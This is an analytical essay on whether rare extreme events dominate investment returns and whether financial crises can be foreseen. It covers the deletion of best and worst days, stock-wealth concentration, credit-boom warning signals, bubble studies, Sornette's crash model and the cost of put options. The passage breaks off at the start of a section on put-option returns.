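Researchers test whether a few days decide an investor's final wealth by removing the largest daily gains or losses from an index's record and calculating what would have been left. In *Black Swans and Market Timing* (2008), Javier Estrada, a finance professor at IESE Business School in Barcelona, did this for the Dow Jones index from 1900 to 2006 and for shorter records from 15 national markets, leaving out dividends. His example of a black swan was 19 October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6 per cent. The fall more than wiped out the gains of the previous 201 trading days, and the index took another 320 trading days to recover.

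The table shows what $100 invested in the Dow at the start of 1900 would have become if the investor had earned nothing on the deleted days.

| Days deleted | Wealth at the end of 2006 | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25,746 | 5.3% |
| 10 best | $9,008 | 4.3% |
| 10 worst | $78,781 | 6.4% |
| 10 best and 10 worst | about $27,600 | 5.4% |
| 100 best | $83 | −0.2% |
| 100 worst | $11,198,734 | 11.5% |

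Estrada did not report the fourth row, but it follows from his other figures. Final wealth is the product of the daily growth factors, so removing a day divides it by that day's factor.

Ten days are 0.03 per cent of this record, yet missing the ten best would have reduced the investor's final sum by 65 per cent. Across the 15 national markets, whose records average 42 years, missing the ten best days would on average have cut final wealth by 50.8 per cent, and avoiding the ten worst would have raised it by 150.4 per cent. According to CXO Advisory, a research review service, Estrada later found larger effects in 16 emerging markets.

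These results support the dominance claim, but less strongly than they seem to. A loss of 65 per cent over 107 years is one percentage point a year, which matters a great deal but sounds less dramatic. An index's long-run growth is also a small remainder after much larger gains and losses have offset each other. The Dow's average daily return was 0.02 per cent and its standard deviation 1.07 per cent, so almost any group of strongly positive days can "account for" the whole gain, and the 100 best days account for more than all of it.

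### How much of this is due to fat tails

Cliff Asness of AQR has argued since 1999 that leaving out the market's best or worst periods would change returns by about as much even without fat tails. AQR's *(So) What If You Miss the Market’s N Best Days?* (2025) reprints his original paper with newer data. The S&P 500 returned 12.3 per cent a year from 1970 to 1996. An investor who held Treasury bills (short-term US government debt) in the 12 best months would have earned 7.2 per cent a year, and one who held them in the 12 worst months 18.1 per cent. When Asness simulated monthly returns from a bell curve with the same average and volatility, the corresponding figures were 7.6 and 17.1 per cent.

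However, he simulated monthly returns, and daily returns have fatter tails. If daily returns had followed a bell curve with the Dow's average and standard deviation, the ten best of 29,190 days would have gained about 3.9 per cent on average, and missing them would have cost about a third of final wealth. The actual ten best days gained 11.1 per cent on average, and missing them cost about two-thirds. Fat tails therefore matter a lot when the test deletes single days but hardly at all when it deletes months, which is what we would expect if returns over longer periods are closer to the bell curve.

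Asness's main complaint is that fund companies use the exercise to argue that nobody should try to time the market. They show customers what happens to somebody who misses the best days, but somebody who avoided the worst days would have done very well. From 1997 to April 2024, missing the ten best days lowered returns by 3.1 percentage points a year, and avoiding the ten worst raised them by 3.6. Asness thinks most people should avoid market timing because they are bad at it, but that the exercise provides no evidence on that point. His firm does a little timing itself, while the fund companies he criticises earn fees from customers who stay invested.

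### The same test with 2020 and 2025 included

According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Guide to Retirement*, $10,000 invested in the S&P 500 from January 2006 to December 2025 grew to $80,619 with dividends included, or 11.0 per cent a year. Without the ten best days, it would have grown to $35,866, or 6.6 per cent a year.

Morningstar's *You can beat the stock market by avoiding its worst days* lists the ten best and ten worst days from January 1990 to mid-March 2026. Multiplying out the listed returns shows that missing the ten best days would have cut final wealth by 55 per cent, while avoiding the ten worst would have multiplied it by 2.4. An investor who missed all 20 would have finished about 7 per cent ahead of one who held throughout, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a year before trading costs.

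Nobody could realistically have avoided the worst days without missing the best, because they fell so close together. Seventeen of the 20 days fall in two stretches, the six months from late September 2008 and the four weeks from 9 March 2020. In March 2020 the index lost 9.5 per cent on the 12th, gained 9.3 per cent on the 13th, and lost 12.0 per cent on the 16th, the next trading day. Morningstar found a median gap of seven days between one of the worst days and one of the best. Panic sellers usually leave after a bad day, and in J.P. Morgan's record most of the best days that fell near a worst day followed it.

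The only recent addition to either list is 9 April 2025, when the S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent after Donald Trump postponed most of the tariffs he had announced a week earlier. According to Hartford Funds' *2025 Illustrates Why Market Timing Is Impossible* (2026), the index gained 17.9 per cent that year despite a spring fall of nearly 19 per cent. Without 9 April, the gain would have been about 7.6 per cent. Investors could have known that markets were turbulent that week, but not what Trump would announce.

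That difference between turbulence and direction leaves some room for a timing strategy. The fund manager Mebane Faber tested one in a 2011 paper that CXO Advisory summarised. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the American market's most extreme days from 1928 to 2010 came when it was below its average price over the previous 200 trading days. Staying out at such times would have avoided many of the worst days and missed many of the best. On Faber's figures, missing both the best and worst 1 per cent of days beat holding throughout, because a gain does not fully recover a loss of the same percentage. But CXO Advisory points out that he identified the extreme days in hindsight and ignored trading costs. Wells Fargo Advisors' *Investment decisions driven by emotions may lead to lower returns* reports a similar small advantage for 1995 to 2025 and says it probably would not cover costs and taxes.

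Crash protection cannot capture the full gain from deleting the worst days either, because a rebound before expiry can erase a put's payout. The example put, with a strike 20 per cent below the market, would have expired worthless in 2025 even if bought at the February peak, although its owner could probably have sold it at a large profit in early April.

### The few companies behind the market's gains

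Returns differ far more between single companies than between single days. Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, measured how many dollars each listed American company had made for its shareholders beyond what the same money would have earned in Treasury bills. He called this shareholder wealth creation. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), he found that the best 4 per cent of companies accounted for the whole net gain of the American market since 1926. The other companies, taken together, only matched Treasury bills.

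*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026), the newest version of the study, covers 29,754 stocks issued by 29,081 companies from 1926 to 2025. The companies created $91 trillion of net wealth, and 46 of them account for half of it. The average stock returned more than 30,000 per cent over its life on the market, but the median stock lost 6.9 per cent. Lorica Partners' *You Don't Need to Pick the Winners*, an adviser's summary of the study, reports that 41.2 per cent of the stocks beat Treasury bills and only 27.6 per cent beat the market.

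The finding that 1,082 companies, or 3.7 per cent, created all the net wealth depends on netting losses against gains, as the deletion exercise does. Another 10,802 companies also beat Treasury bills, and their gains of about $10.7 trillion offset the losses of the 17,197 that fell short. Counting gains alone, 11,884 companies created about $101.6 trillion, and the top 1,082 still made nearly 90 per cent of it. Large daily losses offset the largest daily gains, whereas the losses from failed companies are small beside the gains from successful ones, because a shareholder can lose no more than the whole stake but can gain without limit.

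The pattern also appears outside the United States. The W. P. Carey School of Business's page *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* describes a study of 64,000 stocks worldwide from 1991 to 2020. The top 2.4 per cent of companies accounted for all the net wealth created, and 57.4 per cent of the stocks outside the United States did worse than US Treasury bills.

The count of 46 companies depends partly on when the study ends. Up to 2016, half of the total came from 89 companies. From 2017 to 2025, 13 companies produced half of the $48 trillion in wealth created, and Nvidia, which makes the chips behind most artificial intelligence systems, contributed 9.3 per cent, or about $4.5 trillion. Bessembinder valued these companies at their December 2025 prices. If investors are overpaying for artificial intelligence shares, some of that wealth will disappear and the count will probably rise again.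 The broader finding that a small number of companies create much of the wealth is safer, since it already held before the recent boom.

### Does it take black swans to make a big winner?

A few companies account for most of the market's gains, but sudden, unforeseeable events did not necessarily produce those gains. Many of the highest returns built up slowly. Altria, the tobacco company, had the best record of any share listed for the full century, turning $1 into $4.4 million at 16.5 per cent a year. Vulcan Materials, which produces crushed stone, returned 14.0 per cent a year and turned $1 into about $502,000. The difference of 2.5 percentage points a year made Altria's final sum nearly nine times as large. The 30 shares with the highest lifetime returns had a median return of 13.0 per cent a year, against 10.1 per cent for the market.

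Compounding can produce this concentration even when no single year is extreme. If a large number of shares each gain 50 per cent or lose 40 per cent every year, with equal chances, the average gain is 5 per cent a year, and after 20 years the average share is worth 2.65 times its starting price. The typical share has ten good years and ten bad ones and loses 65 per cent of its value. The luckiest 6 per cent of the shares hold two-thirds of all the wealth, even though no company is better than any other and both possible yearly returns are known in advance.

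Bessembinder's figures therefore support the claim that a few stocks dominate returns more clearly than they support Taleb's explanation of why. Some of the 46 companies probably owed their success to inventions that few people expected, but the return data cannot distinguish these from companies that had a modest advantage for a long time. The data also cannot show whether anybody could have picked the winners. Morrow (2026), in *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, quotes Bessembinder on the "big distinction" between identifying such shares afterwards and identifying them in advance.

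### The barbell and lottery-like shares

Taleb recommends the barbell both to limit losses and to profit from unforeseeable gains. In *The Black Swan* he suggests spreading the risky 10 to 15 per cent of the portfolio over many small, speculative stakes that could return many times their cost. The investor needs to hold enough of these stakes and be able to lose them all, but does not need to know which will succeed.

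How well a barbell does depends heavily on the returns from its speculative part. In the century Bessembinder studied, Treasury bills returned 3.3 per cent a year and shares 10.1 per cent. At those rates, $100 in shares becomes about $685 after 20 years, while the $90 that a barbell investor puts into Treasury bills becomes $172. The remaining $10 must grow to $513, or 51 times its starting value, to match the shares. Taleb would object that nobody can be sure of 10.1 per cent in future. Still, anybody who chooses the barbell to get rich rather than to avoid ruin is relying on a very high return from a collection of long shots.

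Evidence from listed shares suggests that long shots tend to be overpriced. In *Maxing out*, Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw (2011) sorted American shares each month into ten equal groups by their largest one-day gain in the previous month, on the theory that investors see a recent jump as a sign that a share could jump again. In the following month, the group with the largest jumps did worse than the group with the smallest by more than 1 per cent. In an earlier version, summarised in LeCompte's *Overpaying for Jumpy Stocks?*, the gap was 1.03 per cent a month between July 1962 and December 2005, or about 13 per cent a year.

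The three economists attribute this to investors who like shares that resemble lottery tickets and hold too few different shares to spread the risk. Their buying pushes the price up, which lowers later returns. This fits laboratory evidence that people give small chances too much weight. Later researchers found the same pattern on the Turkish market. Others found a larger penalty in later returns in the United States after excluding jumps that came with a company's earnings announcement, which suggests that the overpricing is worst when no such news justifies the jump.

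An ordinary investor could not have earned the 13 per cent, because it ignores trading costs and the strategy requires replacing many of the shares every month and short-selling the jumpiest ones. It also covers only the month after a jump, whereas Altria grew over decades. But the finding matters for the barbell because it shows that a chance of a very large gain can be a poor investment when other people want it too.

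Taleb anticipates part of this objection in *The Black Swan*, where he distinguishes his speculative stakes from lottery tickets, which have known odds and a known maximum prize. But lottery-like shares have neither, and investors still seem to overpay for them. A better reply would be that the barbell's stakes should be in things other people neglect, such as unfashionable research or small private businesses. These share studies do not cover such investments, so the barbell could work there. But an investor would need some ability to recognise neglected opportunities, which is a kind of forecasting skill.

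### Owning all the shares

An investor can also hold the rare winners by owning the whole market through an index fund that holds every company's shares in proportion to its market value. John Bogle, who founded the fund company Vanguard and popularised index funds, put the idea as "Just buy the haystack!", which Morningstar's *Unconventional wisdom* quotes alongside Bessembinder's results.

Suppose a fund puts $1 into each of 1,000 companies. Over the following decades, 600 fail completely, 399 end where they started and one grows a thousandfold. The fund finishes with $1,399. Without the winner, it would have turned $999 into $399. The fund's owner never had to identify the winner or decide when to buy more of it. The winner's share of the fund grew with its price. A fund that reset its holdings to equal amounts every year would have kept selling the winner to buy more of the failures.

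Picking a handful of shares usually misses the best ones. Ten companies chosen at random from Bessembinder's 29,081 would have had a 68 per cent chance of including none of the 1,082 that account for the net wealth. A random 100 would have had an 85 per cent chance of missing all of the top 46. These odds are rough, since the companies were not all listed at the same time, but they help explain why most professional managers with concentrated portfolios fall behind the market, which can happen without any lack of skill.

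Broad ownership is attractive for the same reason as the barbell's speculative part. A fund can lose no more on any one company than it holds in it, but there is no limit on what a winner can add. The fund also holds dull shares, so its owner doesn't pay extra for exciting ones as a group. Estrada drew a similar lesson from his calculations that left out certain days, and recommended broad diversification to limit the harm from bad surprises while keeping some exposure to good ones.

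Owning shares in many companies gives much less protection when nearly all shares fall together, as they did on most of the worst days in Morningstar's list. Bessembinder, whose research makes a strong case for owning the whole market, told CNBC in 2026 that the market could lose half its value in less than a year.

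## Whether past crises could have been foreseen

Several officials who handled the 2008 financial crisis later said that nobody could have foreseen it. Hank Paulson, then US Treasury secretary, called such crises "unpredictable in terms of cause, timing, or the severity". His successor, Tim Geithner, said that nobody could reliably anticipate them. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) quote both men in *Predictable Financial Crises* and reach the opposite conclusion. Warnings made before 2008 do not prove that the crisis was foreseeable, since somebody is always warning of one. A fair test needs a list of past crises, a signal observable beforehand, and a count of how often the signal appeared without a crisis following.

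### Lists of crises

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compiled the best-known list of past financial crises in *This Time Is Different* (2009), which covers banking crises, government defaults, currency collapses and inflation in 66 countries, in some cases over eight centuries. The title is what they think people tell themselves in every boom. They found that banking crises struck rich countries about as often as poor ones, and commonly followed surges in foreign lending and house prices. In the worst banking crises since 1945, share prices fell by more than half on average, after adjusting for inflation.

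This supports Roubini's view that crises recur in recognisable form, but it does not show that they can be predicted. Even if most crises follow booms, most booms may not lead to crises, and a list of crises leaves out the booms that ended without one.

Researchers also decide what counts as a crisis after the event. A later Reinhart and Rogoff list, which covers 70 countries from 1800 to 2010, relies on written accounts of bank runs, failures and bailouts. Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong added a market test. They count a crisis if there was a banking panic, or if bank shares fell by more than 30 per cent and many banks failed. The lists disagree about some cases, such as British crises in 1984 and 1995 that Reinhart and Rogoff record but Baron and his co-authors leave out. Greenwood and colleagues used the list by Baron, Verner and Xiong, in which crises begin in 4.0 per cent of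 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). They got similar results with the other lists.

### Credit growth as a warning

Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, used every year for which they had data, including booms that did not end in a crisis. Their bank lending figures cover 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008, a total of 1,272 country-years. They estimated the chance of a crisis from the growth of inflation-adjusted loans over the previous five years. When that growth was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a crisis in a given year was about 2.8 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average chance was just under 4 per cent. Other economic variables added little predictive power.

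They also measured how well the model separated crisis years from calm ones. The score is equivalent to the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen crisis year as riskier than a randomly chosen calm year, so random guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect model 100. The model scored 72 per cent. For the years after 1983, using only data available before each forecast, it scored 65 per cent, which is modestly better than chance.

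One version scored 95 per cent. It included a separate adjustment for each calendar year, which helped a great deal because crises tend to hit many countries at once. But no forecaster can know the adjustment for a future year. Knowing when the next international wave will come would improve the forecasts more than anything else, and forecasters cannot learn this from lending data.

Greenwood and colleagues got a stronger signal by combining credit growth with asset prices, using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They put a country in the business "red zone" if its three-year rise in business debt, relative to GDP, was in the top fifth of all country-years and its rise in share prices was in the top third. That meant debt had risen by more than 9 per cent of GDP and share prices by about 30 per cent after inflation. The household red zone uses household debt and house prices in the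 same way.

Of the years in the business red zone, 45 per cent were followed by a crisis within three years, as were 37 per cent of those in the household red zone. The figure was about 7 per cent for normal years, when neither credit nor asset prices were growing unusually fast. The signal was much weaker over a single year, with crises following 13 per cent of business red-zone years and 14 per cent of household ones. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006.

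The thresholds rely on hindsight because they come from the whole record, but the four economists found similar results when they set the thresholds from past data only, and when they stopped the analysis before 2008. In 2002, four years before American house prices peaked, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had already shown that rapid growth in credit and asset prices together predicted banking crises in 34 countries between 1970 and 1999.

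### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose crises start in 4 per cent of years, and a signal appears before 70 per cent of them but also in 15 per cent of calm years. Over 1,000 years, the signal would precede 28 of the 40 crises and appear in 144 of the 960 calm years. A crisis would therefore follow only 28 of the 172 signals, or 16 per cent.

Five out of six alarms are false, even though the signal sounds accurate, because calm years are much more common than crises. The signal is still informative, since a crisis is about 11 times as likely in a year with it as in a year without it, when the chance is 12 in 828, or 1.4 per cent.

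The red-zone figures are much higher than 16 per cent, but they count any crisis that began within three years. In the business sample, a crisis began within three years after about 12 per cent of all country-years, so one was a little less than four times as likely after a red-zone year. The imaginary signal also raises the probability fourfold, from 4 to 16 per cent.

A stricter signal produces fewer false alarms but misses more crises. The table gives the results for several versions of the signal. The yellow zone is a looser test, which requires only that debt growth is in the top 40 per cent and price growth in the top two-thirds.

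| Signal | Country-years with the signal | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises preceded by the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both red zones at once | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

Somebody who waited for both red zones before predicting a crisis would have been right four times out of five but would have missed most of the crises. The yellow zone preceded all but nine crises, and seven of those nine came soon after an earlier crisis, as Japan's did in 1997. But the yellow zone covered so much of the sample that any particular warning would have been hard to take seriously.

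The percentages are less precise than they look because warning years come in streaks, and many belong to the single international boom before 2008. The 34 business warnings that proved right preceded only 20 crises. If the 75 warning years count as about 20 independent cases, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 23 to 67 per cent. Even the low end of that range is three times the figure for normal times.

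A lending boom also need not end badly. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel point out that lending can grow quickly because the economy's prospects have improved. The false alarms in the red-zone study fit this fairly well, since economic growth after them was about normal. The four economists concluded that governments should act on the warnings, for instance by making banks hold more capital, unless they think acting on a false alarm does far more harm than ignoring a true one. An investor who sells shares on a false alarm cannot count on the harm being so small.

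### Booms in share prices

The economist and Nobel laureate Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable strong decline, and says nobody has found a systematic way to identify one. He denies that it is useful to call a steep rise a bubble by looking at share prices alone, as many investors do.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on American industries between 1928 and 2012. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had gained at least 100 per cent in two years and had also beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them the shares fell by 40 per cent or more at some point in the next two years. The chance of such a crash rose with the size of the boom:

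| Two-year gain beyond the market's | Chance of a 40% fall within two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. Over the two years after a boom, these industries did about as well as the market, because some of them kept rising. Health shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained more than 65 per cent a year for another three years.

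Booms that ended in a crash tended to have rising volatility, more newly issued shares, a steeper rise towards the end, and larger gains among young companies than old ones. Sales growth did not distinguish them from other booms in the American data. With only 40 cases, four of them from the technology boom of the late 1990s, a researcher who tries a dozen features will find some that work by luck. The three economists allowed for this statistically and still found five features useful. High volatility and share issuance also predicted crashes in foreign industries from 1985 to 2014.

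Crashes after booms look much rarer in whole national markets. Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2015) covers 3,514 market-years from about 40 countries since 1900, including markets that wars and revolutions later closed. In 58 of those years, a market at least doubled after inflation. In the following year, the market lost half its value in four of the 58 cases and doubled again in another four. Over five years, it halved in 17 per cent of cases and doubled in 22 per cent. When a market took three years to double, it halved within the next five years 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent after all three-year periods. By that measure, the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s ended unusually badly.

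These results differ from the industry results partly because of the definitions. An industry is more volatile than a whole market, and a fall of 40 per cent from a later peak is a much easier test to meet than a halving from the starting point. *Bubbles for Fama* counts an industry that gained another 50 per cent and then lost 40 per cent as having crashed, although its shares ended only 10 per cent below the level at which the boom was first visible.

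In *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) repeated Greenwood, Shleifer and You's industry study with data up to 2024 and with a separate set of industries from 1871 to 1938. They found much the same pattern: crashes were more common after booms, but so were further booms, and returns relative to the market were about average. They conclude that a boom predicts volatility but gives little indication of whether prices will rise or fall. In Greenwood, Shleifer and You's data, however, the chance of another 40 per cent gain fell after the largest run-ups, and the samples are too small to settle the disagreement.

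For the American market as a whole, Goetzmann and colleagues counted 394 overlapping three-year periods with a gain of at least 50 per cent. Within five years, the market had gained another 50 per cent after 144 of them and had lost the entire gain after 50. After three-year doublings, full reversals were more common than further doublings, by ten to seven. But only 65 such doublings occurred in 232 years, and many of them overlap, so the difference may reflect one or two historical episodes.

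### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette goes further in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), arguing that the very largest extremes often belong to a separate class with its own causes, and that these causes leave traces before the event. He calls these extremes dragon kings because a king's fortune may be far larger than the distribution of his subjects' wealth would suggest, and a dragon is an animal unlike any other. One of his examples is Paris, which is much too big for the pattern that fits other French cities.

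With Anders Johansen, Sornette studied unbroken runs of daily falls in the Dow Jones index. An exponential curve fitted most of them, but the three largest, in 1914, 1929 and 1987, were far too big for it. If these crashes are outliers, the worst crashes may be easier to foresee than moderate ones, nearly the reverse of Taleb's view. But whether a crash is an outlier depends on the curve. A power law gives very large falls a much higher probability than an exponential curve does, so the same crashes may be unremarkable under a power law.

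Sornette's warning sign is a price that rises at an accelerating rate, with wobbles that come faster and faster. Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and he expressed it in a formula for the logarithm of the price p at time t:

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

Here t_c is the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end. Because the exponent m lies between 0 and 1 and B is negative, the growth rate rises as t_c approaches, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it stays constant. The cosine term adds swings, and ω sets how quickly they shorten. At ω = 6.4, a typical value in Sornette's work, each swing lasts about 2.7 times as long as the next, so a 24-month swing would be followed by one of 9 months and then one of a little over 3 months.

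The proposed cause is that traders copy one another. The more they do so, the greater the risk that they all sell together. Shareholders demand faster gains to make up for this growing risk, which pushes the price up even faster. In the model, a crash is likely near t_c, but a bubble can also fade without one.

The formula has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many rising price series after the event. Forecasts made in advance are better evidence, and Sornette deserves credit for publishing some. In July 2009 his group warned that the bubble in Chinese shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost about a fifth of its value in two weeks. In 2002, however, he and Wei-Xing Zhou had forecast that American shares would fall to a new low in 2004. The market rose by more than a quarter in 2003 and did not come near a new low the following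 year.

Independent tests have been discouraging. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2006), George Chang and James Feigenbaum examined the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash. They found that a simpler model without the wobbles explained the prices better unless they also took account of the crash itself, and that the prices contained almost no information about ω. In *Testing for Financial Crashes Using the Log Periodic Power Law Model* (2013), David Brée and Nathan Joseph fitted the formula to the run-ups before 11 crashes in Hong Kong between 1970 and 2008. The fitted values fell within Johansen and Sornette's specified ranges for only seven of the 11. That would still be respectable if the pattern seldom appeared without a crash, but the study covered only run-ups to crashes, so it could not measure false alarms.

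### Machine-learning models

Central banks now use machine learning to look for warning signs that a simple formula would miss. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues at the Bank of England (2020) trained several such models on annual data for 17 countries from 1870 onwards. Most of them predicted crises better than a standard statistical model. They relied heavily on credit growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, so the more complex models largely confirmed what Schularick and Taylor had found.

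Newer work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, forecasts strain in particular markets instead of national crises. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025) built indicators of trading conditions in American government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. They used random forests, a method that averages many decision trees, to forecast the whole range of possible outcomes. Their forecasts up to a year ahead had errors as much as 27 per cent lower than those of a model that extrapolates from the indicator's past. The best predictors included how easily traders could borrow and how far investors had overextended themselves.

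That is a real improvement, but a comparison with a simple benchmark cannot show how often a warning would be right. The 27 per cent figure is also the best result, not the average.

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (2025), another BIS paper, describes a neural network that learns from more than 100 daily indicators to forecast the gap between the price of yen bought directly with euros and the price of yen bought through dollars. In normal times the gap disappears within seconds, so a persistent gap is a sign of trouble. According to Finextra's *BIS researchers harness AI to forecast financial market dysfunction*, the forecasts extend 60 business days ahead. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) called both approaches promising but described predicting market stress as "an elusive task".

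These models may help a central bank decide which market to watch. They are less useful for an investor who fears a stock market crash, which is a different event from strain in currency trading. More computing power also does little to make up for the shortage of crises to learn from. A network can learn from thousands of days of small currency gaps, but rich countries have had only a few dozen major banking crises since 1945.

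### What an early exit costs

The best evidence that investors might profit from forecasting a crisis comes from bank shares, though a good forecast does not guarantee a profit. Baron and Xiong (2017), in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk*, studied 20 developed economies from 1920 to 2012. They found that after bank lending had grown faster relative to the economy than in about 95 per cent of earlier periods, bank shares returned on average 17.9 per cent less than safe short-term debt over the next two years, and 37.3 per cent less over three years.

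If shareholders had seen the danger, they would have demanded a lower price and earned a higher average return as compensation. Instead they earned much less than a risk-free investment would have paid, and Baron and Xiong infer that they overlooked the crash risk. The analysis used only information available at each date, and the result held for 1950 to 2003, a period that excludes both the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis. But the large booms amounted to only 19 separate episodes, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

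The same neglect seems to have affected lenders. Baron and Xiong note that the cost of insuring the debt of American banks was unusually low in 2006 and early 2007. This weakens the case that market prices give the best warning, and it fits Taleb's view that sellers of protection forget about crashes.

An investor in the broad market would have had a harder time using the warning. The American household red zone appeared in 2002, five years before the crisis. With dividends, the S&P 500 gained about 83 per cent from the end of 2002 to the end of 2007 and then lost 37 per cent in 2008. An investor who held on throughout ended 2008 about 15 per cent ahead, while one who sold at the first warning and bought Treasury bills ended about 17 per cent ahead. An investor who acted on the same signal but waited until the end of 2006 to sell would have avoided a loss of a third.

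The cost of selling early depends on how far prices rise before they fall. An investor who sells before the market falls by a fraction F from its peak, and buys back at the bottom, gains nothing if prices rose by F/(1 − F) between the sale and the peak.

| Eventual fall from the peak | Earlier rise that cancels the benefit of selling |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

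These figures overstate the seller's gain, because hardly anybody buys back at the bottom. In the 21 industry crashes in *Bubbles for Fama*, prices peaked on average six months after the boom first met the definition, and rose by 30 per cent in the meantime. A fall of 40 per cent from that peak leaves the shares 22 per cent below the early seller's price. Avoiding that loss is still worthwhile, but 19 of the 40 industries did not crash, and selling those could be expensive.

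Suppose shares return 10.1 per cent a year and Treasury bills 3.3 per cent, their averages over the last century, and a crisis leaves shares 40 per cent lower after three years. By a rough calculation, selling shares and holding bills for those three years then pays on average only if the chance of a crisis is above about 32 per cent. The business red zone exceeds this threshold at 45 per cent and the household red zone narrowly exceeds it at 37, but a signal that is right 16 per cent of the time falls short. If a crisis leaves shares only 20 per cent lower, the threshold rises to about 43 per cent and only the business red zone exceeds it, by a margin well within the estimate's error. Taxes and trading costs would raise the threshold further.

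### Two public forecasts

Few people who publicly predict crashes give a probability. Mark Spitznagel of Universa has said for years that he expects a "euphoric high" followed by a crash. Ma (2024), in *‘Black Swan’ investor warns the ‘greatest bubble in human history’*, reported in July 2024 that he expected the rally to last some months more, after which shares could lose over half their value. He also thought a recession could begin by the end of that year, but none did.

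By the spring of 2025 the crash Spitznagel expected had grown to about 80 per cent, a fall that the American market has suffered only once, after 1929. In Ma (2025), *‘Black Swan’ investor still sees a ‘euphoric high’ ahead*, he said he had been calling for the high for two and a half years and was still waiting. He correctly dismissed that spring's fall in share prices as a "head fake", and the market recovered and finished the year well ahead. In September 2026 the Israeli business newspaper *Globes* reported that he thought the boom in artificial intelligence had further to go, and that he still expected a wild rally followed by a historic crash.

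Four years after he began, his forecast of a rally has held up well, and his forecast of a crash is unresolved. He advises against trying to pin down a date, so rising prices fit the forecast and falling prices may be the start of the crash. Only a long period of little price movement would be much evidence against it.

Somebody who was sure of an 80 per cent crash would do better to sell at once unless prices first rose fivefold. Spitznagel instead stays in shares with a hedge. Either he is less sure of the size or timescale than the headlines suggest, or he thinks the hedge is cheap enough to let him profit from the rally as well. An investor who reads the forecast but does not own the hedge can't copy the strategy. Universa could also profit even if his forecast is wrong, because its puts can pay in any crash.

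Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, sold every share in his personal portfolio during the fall in American shares in November 2026, according to Edwards (2026) in *Global stocks move upward despite shock warning from Panmure Liberum*. Klement saw a risk of a fall of more than 30 per cent and forecast an S&P 500 of 5,000 for 2027. This forecast is much easier to test because it gives a level and a year, and he risked his own money on it.

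His stated reason was that the index had dropped below its average of the previous 200 days. Mebane Faber's figures, described earlier, suggest that this signal predicts turbulence fairly well but not whether prices will rise or fall. Markets rose on the day the report appeared, with European shares up 2 per cent, but market moves in the first weeks cannot show whether he was right. If the fall comes, he will still have to decide when to buy back.

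### Fragility without a date

Taleb could accept nearly all of this evidence. Rapid growth in debt would correspond to the poor foundations in his bridge example. The red zone does not show when a crisis will come. When a crisis did follow, the business red zone had first appeared 2.9 years earlier on average, and the household red zone 3.7 years earlier. The calendar-year result from Schularick and Taylor is similar, since the missing information was when the wave of crises would arrive.

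Research by Greenwood and colleagues weakens the claim that nobody can put a useful probability on a crisis. They could not say whether the chance of a crisis after a joint boom was 30 or 60 per cent, but they could say that it was several times higher than in normal times. Other people can also check their measure of fragility, because a country is either in the red zone or outside it and the forecast covers a fixed three-year window. Taleb gave no measure or deadline when he judged Saudi Arabia fragile.

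If fragility is visible, Taleb's advice to hedge permanently is harder to defend, because an investor could buy protection only when debt and asset prices have both grown quickly and save the premiums in other years. His best answer is that banking crises are only some of the events that ruin investors. Greenwood and colleagues' sample includes 112 episodes in which bank shares fell by more than 30 per cent, and widespread bank failures accompanied only 41 of them. The American crashes of October 1987 and March 2020 were not banking crises, and an investor who waited for a credit warning could easily have had no protection in either.

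A hedge that follows the credit cycle might protect against crises like that of 2008 at a lower cost than a permanent hedge, but leave the investor exposed to a pandemic or a sudden panic. Whether the saving justifies that exposure depends on how much put options cost in calm years and whether sellers charge more for them once a boom is under way.

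## What crash protection has cost in the options market

Whether Taleb's advice pays depends on what put options cost compared with what they return. Researchers have records of both for American share indices since the 1980s, and most studies have found that buyers lost a large part of their premiums. Taleb thinks these studies miss the puts that matter, which pay only in a very deep crash.

### What buyers got back

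The usual measurement assumes that an investor buys a put with about a month to run on the third Friday of each month, when the old contracts expire, and holds it to expiry. The return is the payout divided by the premium, minus one, so a put that costs 20 points and pays 50 returns 150 per cent. In most months the put expires worthless, for a return of −100 per cent. Holding to expiry means the investor pays the dealer's margin only once. For puts with strike prices well below the market, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was about 10 per cent of the price in the mid-2000s.

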